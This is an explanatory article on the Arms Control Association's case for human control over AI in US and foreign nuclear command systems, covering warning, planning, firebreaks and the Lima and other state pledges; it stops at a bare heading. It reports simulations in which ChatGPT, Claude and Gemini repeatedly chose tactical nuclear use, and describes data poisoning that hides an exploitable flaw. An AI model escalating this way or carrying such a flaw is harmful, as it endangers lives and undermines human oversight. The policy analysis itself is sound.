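# The Arms Control Association on Human Control over AI in Nuclear Command

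## The Arms Control Association and how a nuclear launch is ordered

The Arms Control Association is a nonpartisan membership organisation in Washington that promotes public understanding of and support for arms control. Members, private donors and foundations fund its work. It began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and became independent a year later, according to the Association's *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*. Its first two board chairs, William Foster and Gerard Smith, had both negotiated nuclear treaties for the United States. The Association also lobbies. For example, it campaigned for the New START treaty with Russia in 2010 and pressed Congress in 2020 to deny money for new nuclear tests.

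Three people do much of the Association's work on AI and nuclear command. Daryl Kimball, the executive director, speaks for the organisation. Xiaodon Liang, the senior policy analyst, covers US nuclear policy and budgets and leads the Association's work with Congress, according to a profile by the European Leadership Network, a partner in the Association's research on new military technologies. Michael Klare, who taught peace and security studies in Massachusetts until 2018, is a senior visiting fellow and secretary of the board.

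The Association publishes a monthly journal, *Arms Control Today*. It states its own position in the journal's editorials, which run under the heading "Focus", and in its issue briefs, its fact sheets and Kimball's public remarks. The journal's news stories report what governments and others have done, and its feature articles give the opinion of whoever signed them, often an outsider. Klare's articles fall somewhere between the Association's position and personal opinion. They carry only his name, but in 2023 the Association reissued a set of them as its own report, and in the preface he wrote as "We at the Arms Control Association".

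### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. This power, known as sole authority, rests mostly on policy and custom, with support from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) dates its first formal statement to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must obey a legal order. Doubts about an order's legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

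Preparation for a nuclear launch starts long before any crisis. Each president issues guidance, or keeps a predecessor's, on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The Pentagon turns that guidance into targets and then into strike plans, which lawyers review against the law of war. The "black book" contains a simplified menu of these plans. It is kept in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Planners at US Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces, keep revising the plans. In a crisis they could also draw up a small new strike fairly quickly, but they would not have time to design a large one.

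Infrared satellites would detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' engines. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command, to the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers judge how confident they are that the attack is real. Ground radars can detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. The radars matter because US warning procedure draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A fault that produces a false reading in an infrared sensor should not produce one in a radar as well.

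Meanwhile, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and eventually the president. In a sudden mass attack, they would probably call the president at once. The head of Strategic Command would explain the strike options, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could give advice. Knight-Boyle points out that any of them might be out of reach and that the president need not listen. If the president wants to discuss a strike, the Pentagon centre opens a formal decision conference. The president may choose an option from the book, ask for a different one, or wait.

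To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code printed on a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon centre then turns the order into an encrypted emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and could send it within a minute. Missile crews and submarine officers compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes to check whether the order is genuine. Nobody asks them to judge whether it is wise. A submarine could fire about 15 minutes after receiving the message.

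A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast perhaps half that. If the president wanted to "launch on warning", that is, fire before the enemy's warheads landed, the whole sequence would have to fit within that time. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. The president might have to decide before radar had confirmed what the satellites detected.

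Critics and defenders of prompt launch disagree about how often a president would have only ten minutes to decide. Critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, since submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and that no president would now read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. The United States is deliberately vague about its intentions. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of AI and nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, finds it unclear whether US plans centre on firing at the first firm warning, after the first detonations, or once the attack is over. A president considering using nuclear weapons first might have days or weeks to decide. The ten-minute case is the hardest, and it is the main reason given for automating parts of the sequence.

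### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, which in the United States is done by the president. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. By some estimates, US NC3 comprises about 250 separate systems. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design.

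The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. Cortino and Murphy list them under NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, assigns the same five to NC2 and treats NC3 as the means of performing them, which is clearer. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote the article for *Arms Control Today* as an outside author. The last column below lists possible uses of AI that he and Hays discuss.

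| Function | What it covers | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces | Work on weapon safety, security and reliability |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons | Mission analysis, drafting possible courses of action |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Combining sensor data, spotting false alarms, analysing intelligence, tracking enemy submarines |
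| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider nuclear use | Decision-support systems that propose or compare options |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | Managing communications under attack; at the extreme, automating the launch itself |

The risks differ greatly from row to row. Shanahan sees clear value and little danger in AI for weapon safety. Situation monitoring is harder to judge. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, giving more people more time to confer, while a mistake at the same point would reach everyone who depends on the warning.

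Accounts differ somewhat on how far this has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. But six months earlier, in testimony that Hays quotes, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and spoke of opportunities to adopt it in the nuclear systems architecture. That is a statement of intent, though Cotton did not describe a deployed system. He added that AI would stay subordinate to human authority and that a human would remain "in the loop".

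### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" has an older and narrower definition than its use in nuclear policy suggests. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, takes the definition from the Pentagon. Under that 2012 definition, a human is in the loop when a weapons system "require[s] human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human is on the loop when the system can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In a fully automated system, the human is out of the loop.

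The 2012 wording is about weapons that engage targets, so it fits a drone operator much better than a president. Suppose software has filtered the warning data and ranked the options, and the president approves the top one with four minutes left. This meets the test because a human has selected and authorised the strike, but the test doesn't help in judging how much the president understood.

US policy is broader than that on paper. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, and the Trump administration repeated the promise in similar words in May 2026. "Informing" seems to cover warning and advice as well as the launch. But the Arms Control Association points out that governments have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and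 that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

### How the Association's position grew

The Association's case against automation goes back to *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020), an article in the April 2020 issue of its journal, named after the computer in *The Terminator*. Klare noted that the Pentagon had asked for $7 billion in a single year to modernise NC3, more than for any one new bomber, submarine or missile. He conceded that the official plans did not name automation as a goal, but he expected it anyway because some new missiles could arrive in as little as five minutes, cyberattacks moved even faster, and commanders already had more sensor data than they could absorb. AI could sift the data and suggest responses.

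A few analysts wanted to go further. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed, on the security website War on the Rocks, a system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces by itself. At a conference that September, Klare asked Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, whether he had doubts about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan said that this was the one area where he paused. He was blunter about the Lowther and McGiffin proposal, saying, "No. We do not."

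Klare worried less about a machine with launch authority than that conventional automation might spread into nuclear command. The Pentagon was building Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network meant to collect data from every kind of sensor and pass it to combat units at machine speed. AI advice on how to respond was to follow later. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had called this network and NC3 "intertwined". Klare reasoned that in a crisis, data from a conventional battle could flow automatically into nuclear warning systems, change their assessment of the threat and raise the alert level without anyone planning it.

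He then gave several reasons to distrust AI systems. Systems trained on data can carry hidden biases, fail in ways nobody can explain, and be hacked or deliberately deceived. They cannot discern intent, so they may mistake a routine troop rotation for preparation for an attack. The two bombings of Japan are the only nuclear attacks to learn from, and simulations cannot show how real leaders would behave. Leaders under stress may also trust a computer over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. If rival states each automate in secret, their systems could react to one another and start a "flash war", much as trading algorithms have caused sudden stock market crashes.

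Some of these arguments have held up better than others. Klare's example of human judgement was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 received an electronic warning of a US missile attack and told his superiors that he thought it was a computer error, which it was. Klare wrote that machines are incapable of such doubts. That is too strong, since a program can attach a low probability to a warning, and today's systems handle context far better than those of 2020. The shortage of data is a stronger objection, because better software does not supply examples of wars that never happened, while the flash war remains a thought experiment.

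One of his cases also shows that a human in the loop can be a weak safeguard. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case a US strike killed its leaders. If the system detected a nuclear explosion and received no communication from Moscow, it would alert launch officers, who had permission to fire without further orders from the political leadership.

Klare proposed modest remedies: rigorous testing, closer oversight by Congress, and talks among the United States, Russia and China about the dangers. He closed by insisting that humans, "not machines, must exercise ultimate control".

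In February 2023 the Association published the argument under its own name. *Assessing the Dangers: Emerging Military Technologies and Nuclear (In)Stability* (Klare, 2023) reworked six of Klare's journal articles into a report that also covered autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. It states the belief that public debate paid too much attention to the benefits of such technologies and too little to their risks. The chapter on nuclear command kept most of the 2020 text and strengthened the claim about merging networks. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, had told senators in March 2022 that the conventional and nuclear systems "have to be overlapped to a great extent". His testimony is much firmer support than Klare had in 2020, but it shows only that the networks would be connected, not that AI would run the nuclear side.

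The report also took up the analyst Paul Scharre's proposal for military "circuit breakers", which would prevent automated systems from taking extreme steps without authenticated human approval. They are modelled on the rules that halt stock trading when prices move too fast. The report proposed that diplomacy start with expert meetings and progress to unilateral restraint, official talks and eventually formal agreements.

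From late 2024, the Association's emphasis moved to what happens before the launch decision. It published an issue brief that November, the same month that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan's article followed in 2025, and then a project on firebreaks, which are deliberate breaks in a command system that stop an automated output from leading to nuclear use. Klare had already warned in 2020 that humans might keep the final authority while machines did most of the assessing and narrowed the choices. But by late 2024 all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty had endorsed some form of human control, which left less to debate about the launch decision itself and more about the minutes and systems that lead up to it.

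## Why the Association says a human launch decision is not enough

The disagreement is over AI that only informs or advises the people who could order a nuclear strike. Almost nobody in this debate wants a machine to give the order. Supporters of advisory AI expect it to give a president better information and more time. The Association believes it could help start a nuclear war even if every nuclear power kept its promise to leave the launch decision to a human.

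Most of the Association's reasons appear in *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, a November 2024 issue brief by Klare and Liang. They want every nuclear power to promise that humans will make any decision to launch, but they argue that nuclear war could still start in several ways.

### How a limited strike could go wrong

Entanglement, the sharing of systems between conventional and nuclear forces, can make an attack on one look like an attack on the other. Klare and Liang regard some entanglement as inevitable because nuclear missions need conventional support.

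The Association asks the reader to imagine two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, at the start of a conflict. A plans a limited strike on B's conventional forces. Normally, A's staff would check each target for the risk of escalation. For example, a command post may serve B's nuclear forces as well as its army. If A destroyed it, B might conclude that A was trying to disable B's nuclear weapons before a larger attack.

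Suppose A gives part of this planning to AI. The software compares options faster than the staff could and considers more factors, which Klare and Liang accept as a possible benefit. But if its developers wrote it badly or trained it on incomplete data, it may give too little weight to escalation and recommend a strike on one of the shared sites. If A's weapons are also partly autonomous, each group involved may assume that another has checked the danger.

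B's leaders then lose part of their nuclear command system and have to decide what that means. If they launched nuclear weapons, both countries would still have kept the promise, because humans in B would have made the decision and nobody in A would have considered a nuclear strike. B might have no AI in its nuclear forces.

The scenario exposes a real gap, but it does not show how likely such a mistake is. Human planners can also misjudge which sites an enemy shares, and Klare and Liang do not estimate whether software would do so more often. If A's intelligence about B is wrong, a careful human check may also miss the mistake.

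Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, describes a similar danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025). In his example, an AI has authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may interpret the attack as strategic. Lin is more open to military AI than the Association, which makes his agreement on this point somewhat more persuasive.

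### Finding the weapons that are meant to survive

A second-strike force is the set of nuclear weapons that a country expects to survive an enemy's first attack, so that it can strike back. A country that is confident it can strike back has less reason to fire early. AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy find the weapons.

Missile submarines are the usual example. Some analysts have suggested that swarms of underwater drones could track them through important sea passages. Klare and Liang doubt this will happen soon, because navies have not yet mastered the necessary sensors, such as those that use lasers or measure magnetic disturbances. They expect mobile land-based missile launchers to become vulnerable sooner. Finding one takes constant surveillance and knowledge of its crew's routines. Reconnaissance drones and software that combines radar, satellite and electronic data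 could help with both.

If one country showed that it could hunt down such launchers, a rival might respond by putting more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning. If reconnaissance drones searched for the launchers during a crisis, the defender might mistake one for an attack drone, or a faulty one might damage a launcher. A defender on high alert could take either event for the start of a larger attack.

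Shanahan and Lin both accept that AI tracking could make a first strike more tempting. Rules on nuclear command would do little to reduce this danger, since the AI would belong to conventional surveillance forces. The danger is still a forecast, though, and depends on how well the other side learns to hide its forces.

### Warning software and simulated attacks

Klare and Liang also think it is too early to rely on AI for pattern analysis in early warning, mainly because real data is scarce, as Klare had pointed out in 2020. Developers would have to train the software on simulations, and it might overfit, learning patterns that hold only in the training data.

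Suppose the simulations' designers assumed that an attacker's bases always stop radio transmissions the day before an attack. After thousands of simulated surprise attacks, the software might treat radio silence as strong evidence of an attack, although an exercise could explain it equally well. Tests might not reveal the mistake if the test cases came from the same simulations. In Klare and Liang's own examples, the software mistakes a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the prelude to a nuclear attack.

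This objection is weaker for recognising a missile launch, because countries test missiles regularly and sensors have recorded plenty of real launches. It is much stronger for judging whether a series of events means that an enemy is preparing for nuclear war.

Lin cites a false alarm in November 1979, caused by a training tape that ended up in an operational US command computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI combining that data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond the data to recognize that the alarm was false. An AI with its own connection to the radars might have noticed that they showed nothing unusual, so the case counts more against relying on a single stream of data than against using AI.

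An enemy could also deliberately corrupt the training data, which is known as data poisoning. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed this in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), a public debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He said that a poisoned system can appear to work normally while containing a flaw for the attacker to exploit later. Klare and Liang add that poisoning may also endanger the attacker, because a government that believes it has sabotaged its rival's warning system may take greater risks in a crisis, and that belief may be wrong. They give no example from a real nuclear system, and an attacker would first need access to the data.

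### Shanahan's wider warning

Shanahan extends the argument to AI beyond nuclear command. He considers AI with launch authority the gravest danger, but also one that people understand and can ban fairly easily. He is more concerned that AI used elsewhere may give leaders false confidence in what they know.

Small errors can grow as they move between connected systems. For example, an image-recognition program might mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher. A language model could then include the launcher in a summary of enemy activity, and a planning tool could raise its estimate of the threat. When the information reached Strategic Command, it might seem to come from several sources, even though they all depended on the same mistake. If one AI model processed both the satellite and the radar data, the two sources that US warning procedure requires would no longer be fully independent.

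These tools can influence nuclear decisions without being part of NC3. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their view of events. For example, an analyst could use a language model for a routine assessment that later informs nuclear planning. Shanahan also expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and warns that enforcing limits on an agent will be harder than directing it towards a task. Enemies could add to the confusion with faked recordings of political leaders.

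In his 2025 article, Shanahan called language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Although models have improved a great deal since then, he said in a September 2026 speech at an Association event, *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, that the year's developments had made the risks worse. He thinks the most advanced models increase automation bias and also bring a more insidious risk, which he calls "epistemic capture". The term suggests a deeper dependence on AI, consistent with his warning that it may shape "what commanders believe to be true". Commanders would then have little independent knowledge with which to question it.

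There is evidence that people in the loop can lose control. In the CSIS debate, Scharre cited the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators were nominally in charge, but they did not understand how the automation would behave in a complicated war. The case is more persuasive than a laboratory study because it involved trained crews and real weapons. However, an air defence crew has less time and fewer advisers than a president, so the case does not show how often a president would make the same mistake.

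Experiments on nuclear decisions have to use substitutes for the people who would make them. *AI nuclear integration evidence of automation bias* describes one experiment that used language models in place of human participants. At best, such a test shows how models respond to a survey, which is weak evidence of how a frightened leader would decide.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in simulated conflicts, including border skirmishes and competition for resources. All three used tactical nuclear weapons repeatedly in nearly all the simulations, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne considers the result relevant because strategists already use these models for advice, though he does not think anyone is about to let a chatbot launch missiles.

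In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a researcher writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, objects that such abstract scenarios offer little insight into real escalation. The objection is fair, because the models were fighting each other and no human adviser or president could reject their proposals. A model may also play a national leader differently from how it would advise one. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's advice will be cautious.

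### How much AI is already in use

The Association has published conflicting accounts of how far the nuclear powers have gone in adding AI to nuclear command. In November 2024 Klare and Liang wrote that China, Russia and the United States were installing AI for data analysis and decision support in both their nuclear and conventional command systems. Ten months later the Association's journal published a statement by Shanahan that there was no evidence of any such plan for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) itself. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball quotes this testimony in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), his remarks to an assembly of Nobel laureates that July.

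The three statements differ in scope. Correll was talking about analyzing "vast data streams" and about a workforce that uses AI first. His sentence does not mention a particular nuclear system, and Strategic Command does much besides operating NC3. Shanahan's statement covers only direct use in NC3 and in formal decision procedures, and he thought indirect use was almost certain. Klare and Liang make the broadest claim, which covers both data analysis and decision support in three countries.

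The definition of AI also matters. Sarah Mineiro, a consultant who argued for more AI in the CSIS debate, said in January 2025 that AI was already present in almost all of US NC3. Her examples included designing computer chips and processing images and signals from missile-warning sensors. She used a US legal definition that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Shanahan's statement is hard to defend under that definition, but both accounts can be true if he meant newer systems such as language models.

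It is reasonable to believe that some machine learning already helps process warning data in the United States, but there is no public evidence that it is part of the president's formal decision procedure. Klare and Liang's claim about Russia and China is harder to check because, as Lin points out, the public does not know how any country uses AI for specific tasks in nuclear command and control.

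Nuclear uses of AI also seem to be a fairly low priority for the Pentagon. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that these uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although the Pentagon is bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity. This makes the direct danger less urgent but Shanahan's concern about neighbouring systems more urgent, because AI is spreading fastest in planning and intelligence.

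### The case for AI advice

Strategic Command's main argument for AI is "decision advantage", the ability to understand events and act on them faster than an enemy. Kimball reports that in October 2024 its commander said advanced AI would provide this advantage and strengthen deterrence. The commander also saw a chance to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively, but the Association considers that integration dangerous.

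Mineiro made the best case for using AI in the CSIS debate. Analysts spend part of a missile's flight time identifying the missile and working out its path. If AI did this two minutes faster, a president with ten minutes to decide would have twelve. She also wanted to use AI to model conflicts and run exercises to better prepare officials.

Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both speakers, added that humans also have a poor record. In 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours. During that time a crew flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and no one noticed they were missing. Scharre had mentioned the incident as a reason not to trust the armed forces with AI, but Andrews thought an automated reminder might have prevented it.

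Scharre agreed that simple checks could help. He replied to the point about time that an early prediction is of little use if leaders cannot tell whether to believe it, and that it might only add to the confusion. He also said that nuclear command cannot learn from its accidents the way developers of self-driving cars learned from theirs on real roads.

Mineiro's position was closer to the Association's than the motion suggested. She did not want AI to devise the response to a nuclear attack. She also admitted that if AI contributed to a bad decision, it would not always be possible to trace who was responsible. She and Scharre mainly disagreed about processing warning data, where speed is most valuable and a false alarm most dangerous.

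Lin proposes judging each use of AI separately and rejects a general answer. He considers a use less risky if mistakes have small consequences, businesses already do something similar, and people have time to review the output and can check it against a clear right answer. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and there is a way to limit the damage from a failure. A use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets.

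Software that predicts when a missile part will need replacing does well on this test, but software that recommends a response during an attack does badly because there is hardly any time for review and no clear right answer. Lin also believes AI could strengthen human control in some places, for example by flagging warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons for a human to investigate.

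However, he agrees with the Association that a human in the loop is not enough, because a president whose only information came from an automated system could not judge the system's advice.

### The proposed safeguards

The Association wants governments to build firebreaks into their command systems. Klare and Liang propose in their brief to separate early-warning systems from those that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to translate the output of the first for the second. Kimball wants AI that assists with warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority. A false alarm or a corrupted file then could not set off a launch by itself.

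US officers already assess warnings before the president makes a decision, so for the United States the proposal would mostly prevent modernisation from removing those officers. It deals well with software faults but less well with automation bias, because an officer who trusts a mistaken warning will pass it on. It would not prevent the limited strike in Klare and Liang's own scenario, where the mistake comes from conventional planning software. Preventing that strike would require separate checks on how such software handles shared sites.

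Kimball also opposes using AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or for "adaptive" targeting once a war has gone nuclear. He fears that a president with very little time might receive a menu of responses devised by algorithms. For further discussion, he points to "Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control", an article by José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender in the December 2025 issue of *Arms Control Today*.

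Lin's test would treat wartime and peacetime targeting differently. He sees less risk in using software to choose targets ahead of time, because people can examine its work, than in using it during a war. The case for a ban is therefore much stronger for wartime targeting than for peacetime planning. A possible reply is that presidents choose from plans that others prepared long before, so a flaw that the reviewers missed could still be there in a crisis.

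Klare and Liang recommend replacing the ageing parts of NC3 with systems that do the same jobs and keep the same layers of human oversight. Engineers would improve reliability and cybersecurity but leave out unnecessary software functions, since complex systems can fail in ways that nobody predicted. This is sensible, but the limit may be hard to maintain, because cybersecurity is one of the improvements they would allow and is also where Scharre and Depp report that AI is entering NC3.

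Other proposals aim to find out where AI is already in use. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and wants experts to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends regular independent reviews of the risk of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, updated to account for AI. Reviews cannot prevent such use by themselves, but a government needs them to know whether its safeguards are in the right places.

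Kimball's most ambitious proposal is to move away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. A president who did not have to decide before enemy warheads landed would have less need for fast AI advice and more time to discover a false alarm. Lin similarly argues that a country that gave up its missiles in silos, which an enemy could destroy in a first strike, would not need to launch on warning. A false alarm would then be less dangerous, whether or not AI had caused it. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo missiles.

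## What the Association wants from the US–China statement on human control

A government could adopt most of these safeguards alone, but it would still not know what its rivals were doing. The Association therefore wants the nuclear powers to make promises to one another. The United States and China made one on human control in November 2024. Their one-sentence statement includes no definitions or means of verification, and people disagree about whether it makes nuclear war less likely.

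Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They agreed that people must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and said that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Kimball attributes both statements to the US and Chinese readouts of the meeting, so they are better supported than some later summit results, which only the US government reported.

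In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted Washington to discuss with Russia and China how AI might affect stability in a crisis. The Lima statement achieved much of the first aim with China, but sustained talks have not followed.

The Arms Control Association calls promises of this kind "meaningful first steps". In the September editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) described the human-in-the-loop principle as "necessary" but "insufficient". He objected to the missing definitions and to the lack of any way for governments to hold one another to account.

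### How the promises differ

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, which does not mention Israel or North Korea.

| Who and when | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons, however Britain uses AI around them |
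| United States, United Kingdom and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information and advice, and carrying out the decision |
| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all such actions when a president starts or ends nuclear use | The same steps, including the order to stop |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision alone |
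| China, November 2025 | Humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and control "all relevant weapons systems" | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field | All nuclear matters, but loosely |
| Pakistan, in a statement to the United Nations | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, to a stricter but undefined standard |

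The difference between the August 2022 wording and the Lima wording matters most. If satellites report a missile launch, the 2022 wording requires people to stay in control while officers judge the warning and when the order goes out to the crews. The Lima wording requires human control only over the president's choice, so software could assess the warning, write the list of options and pass on the order without either country breaking its promise.

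The Lima sentence also doesn't specify when a human has to decide. A leader could switch on a system that fires by itself if it detects an attack, then claim that a human made the decision because he had made it in advance. The Soviet Perimeter system came fairly close to this, although officers still had to fire the missiles.

The 2022 wording also has gaps. Each government decides for itself which actions are "critical", and the promise does not cover conventional attacks that might provoke a nuclear reply. Kimball writes, without giving details, that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan, using autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting against infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. If he is right, the attack would have been compatible with the promise India made the following February, which covers only decisions about nuclear weapons.

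When the Trump administration restated the US promise in May 2026, it added "in all cases" but left out "all actions critical to". On a strict reading, the new version might allow a long automated process with one person at the end. The Association treats it as the same policy, and the change may just be loose drafting.

The United States has had mixed success in getting other countries to adopt the broader wording. In 2023 the State Department included it in the original draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines for many countries. Kimball notes that the current text omits it and that diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration. The clause reappeared in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in Seoul. The United States, Britain, France and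 Pakistan endorsed that document, but the Association's fact sheet records no endorsement by China, Russia or India. Biden may have settled for the narrower sentence in Lima because Xi would accept nothing broader.

In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "traceability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The Association also complains about missing definitions, though it wants governments to negotiate them rather than leave the terms out. Pakistan supports the phrase "meaningful human control" that Russia rejects, which suggests that a text for all seven countries would be hard to write.

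### What the Association would add

Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to formally commit to "effective human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He would prefer a binding agreement but would accept coordinated action, which could mean each government making the same promise separately. He doesn't think national policies and executive orders are enough, because the next leader can change them.

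Apart from the word "effective", this is close to what Biden and Xi already affirmed, and like their statement it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball relies on other measures, including technical talks on firebreaks, to cover the steps before that decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature article in the November issue of its journal, likewise calls for agreements that turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards".

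Under Kimball's plan, military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks. The reports would go to a standing group of governmental experts, which could also consider further limits. Independent auditors would check that armed forces were following best practice. Kimball does not specify who the auditors would be or what they could see. China and the United States seem unlikely to open their nuclear command software to foreigners, so the auditors would probably have to be nationals with security clearances, who would reassure their own government more than its rivals.

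The reporting proposal builds on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, which deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution urges nuclear powers that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight of such systems, and establishing that the systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers the systems as well as the decision and asks governments to explain how control will work. However, the Assembly cannot force governments to comply, and each would write its own policy. An expert group would at least give other countries a place to ask questions about those policies.

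Kimball wants the United States to start separate talks with Russia and China immediately. He thinks talks among all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) might produce results, but he worries that their forces and doctrines differ so much that five-way talks could become an excuse for doing nothing.

To improve the atmosphere, Kimball proposes that all five countries freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 and China about 550, including silos without missiles in them. China is still expanding its forces, and a freeze would keep it well below the other two, so it has an obvious reason to refuse. Kimball wisely does not make the freeze a condition for talks on AI. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction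 and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments may find it easier to cooperate on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear questions. If so, making AI talks depend on a freeze would put the easier agreement at risk.

Larger meetings have achieved little so far. The NPT's members hold a review conference every five years, and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. According to Kimball, the five nuclear powers forced out any passage that committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to treat discussions as urgent. The conference also "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons", according to another Arms Control Association feature article, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The United States, Russia and France did not produce a common statement on human control, although each had mentioned it in its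 national report to the conference and they could have based a statement on those reports.

Kimball gives some credit to the summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña since 2023. But he thinks they cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear weapons, and they lack support from the United States, Russia and China.

### Two summits in 2026

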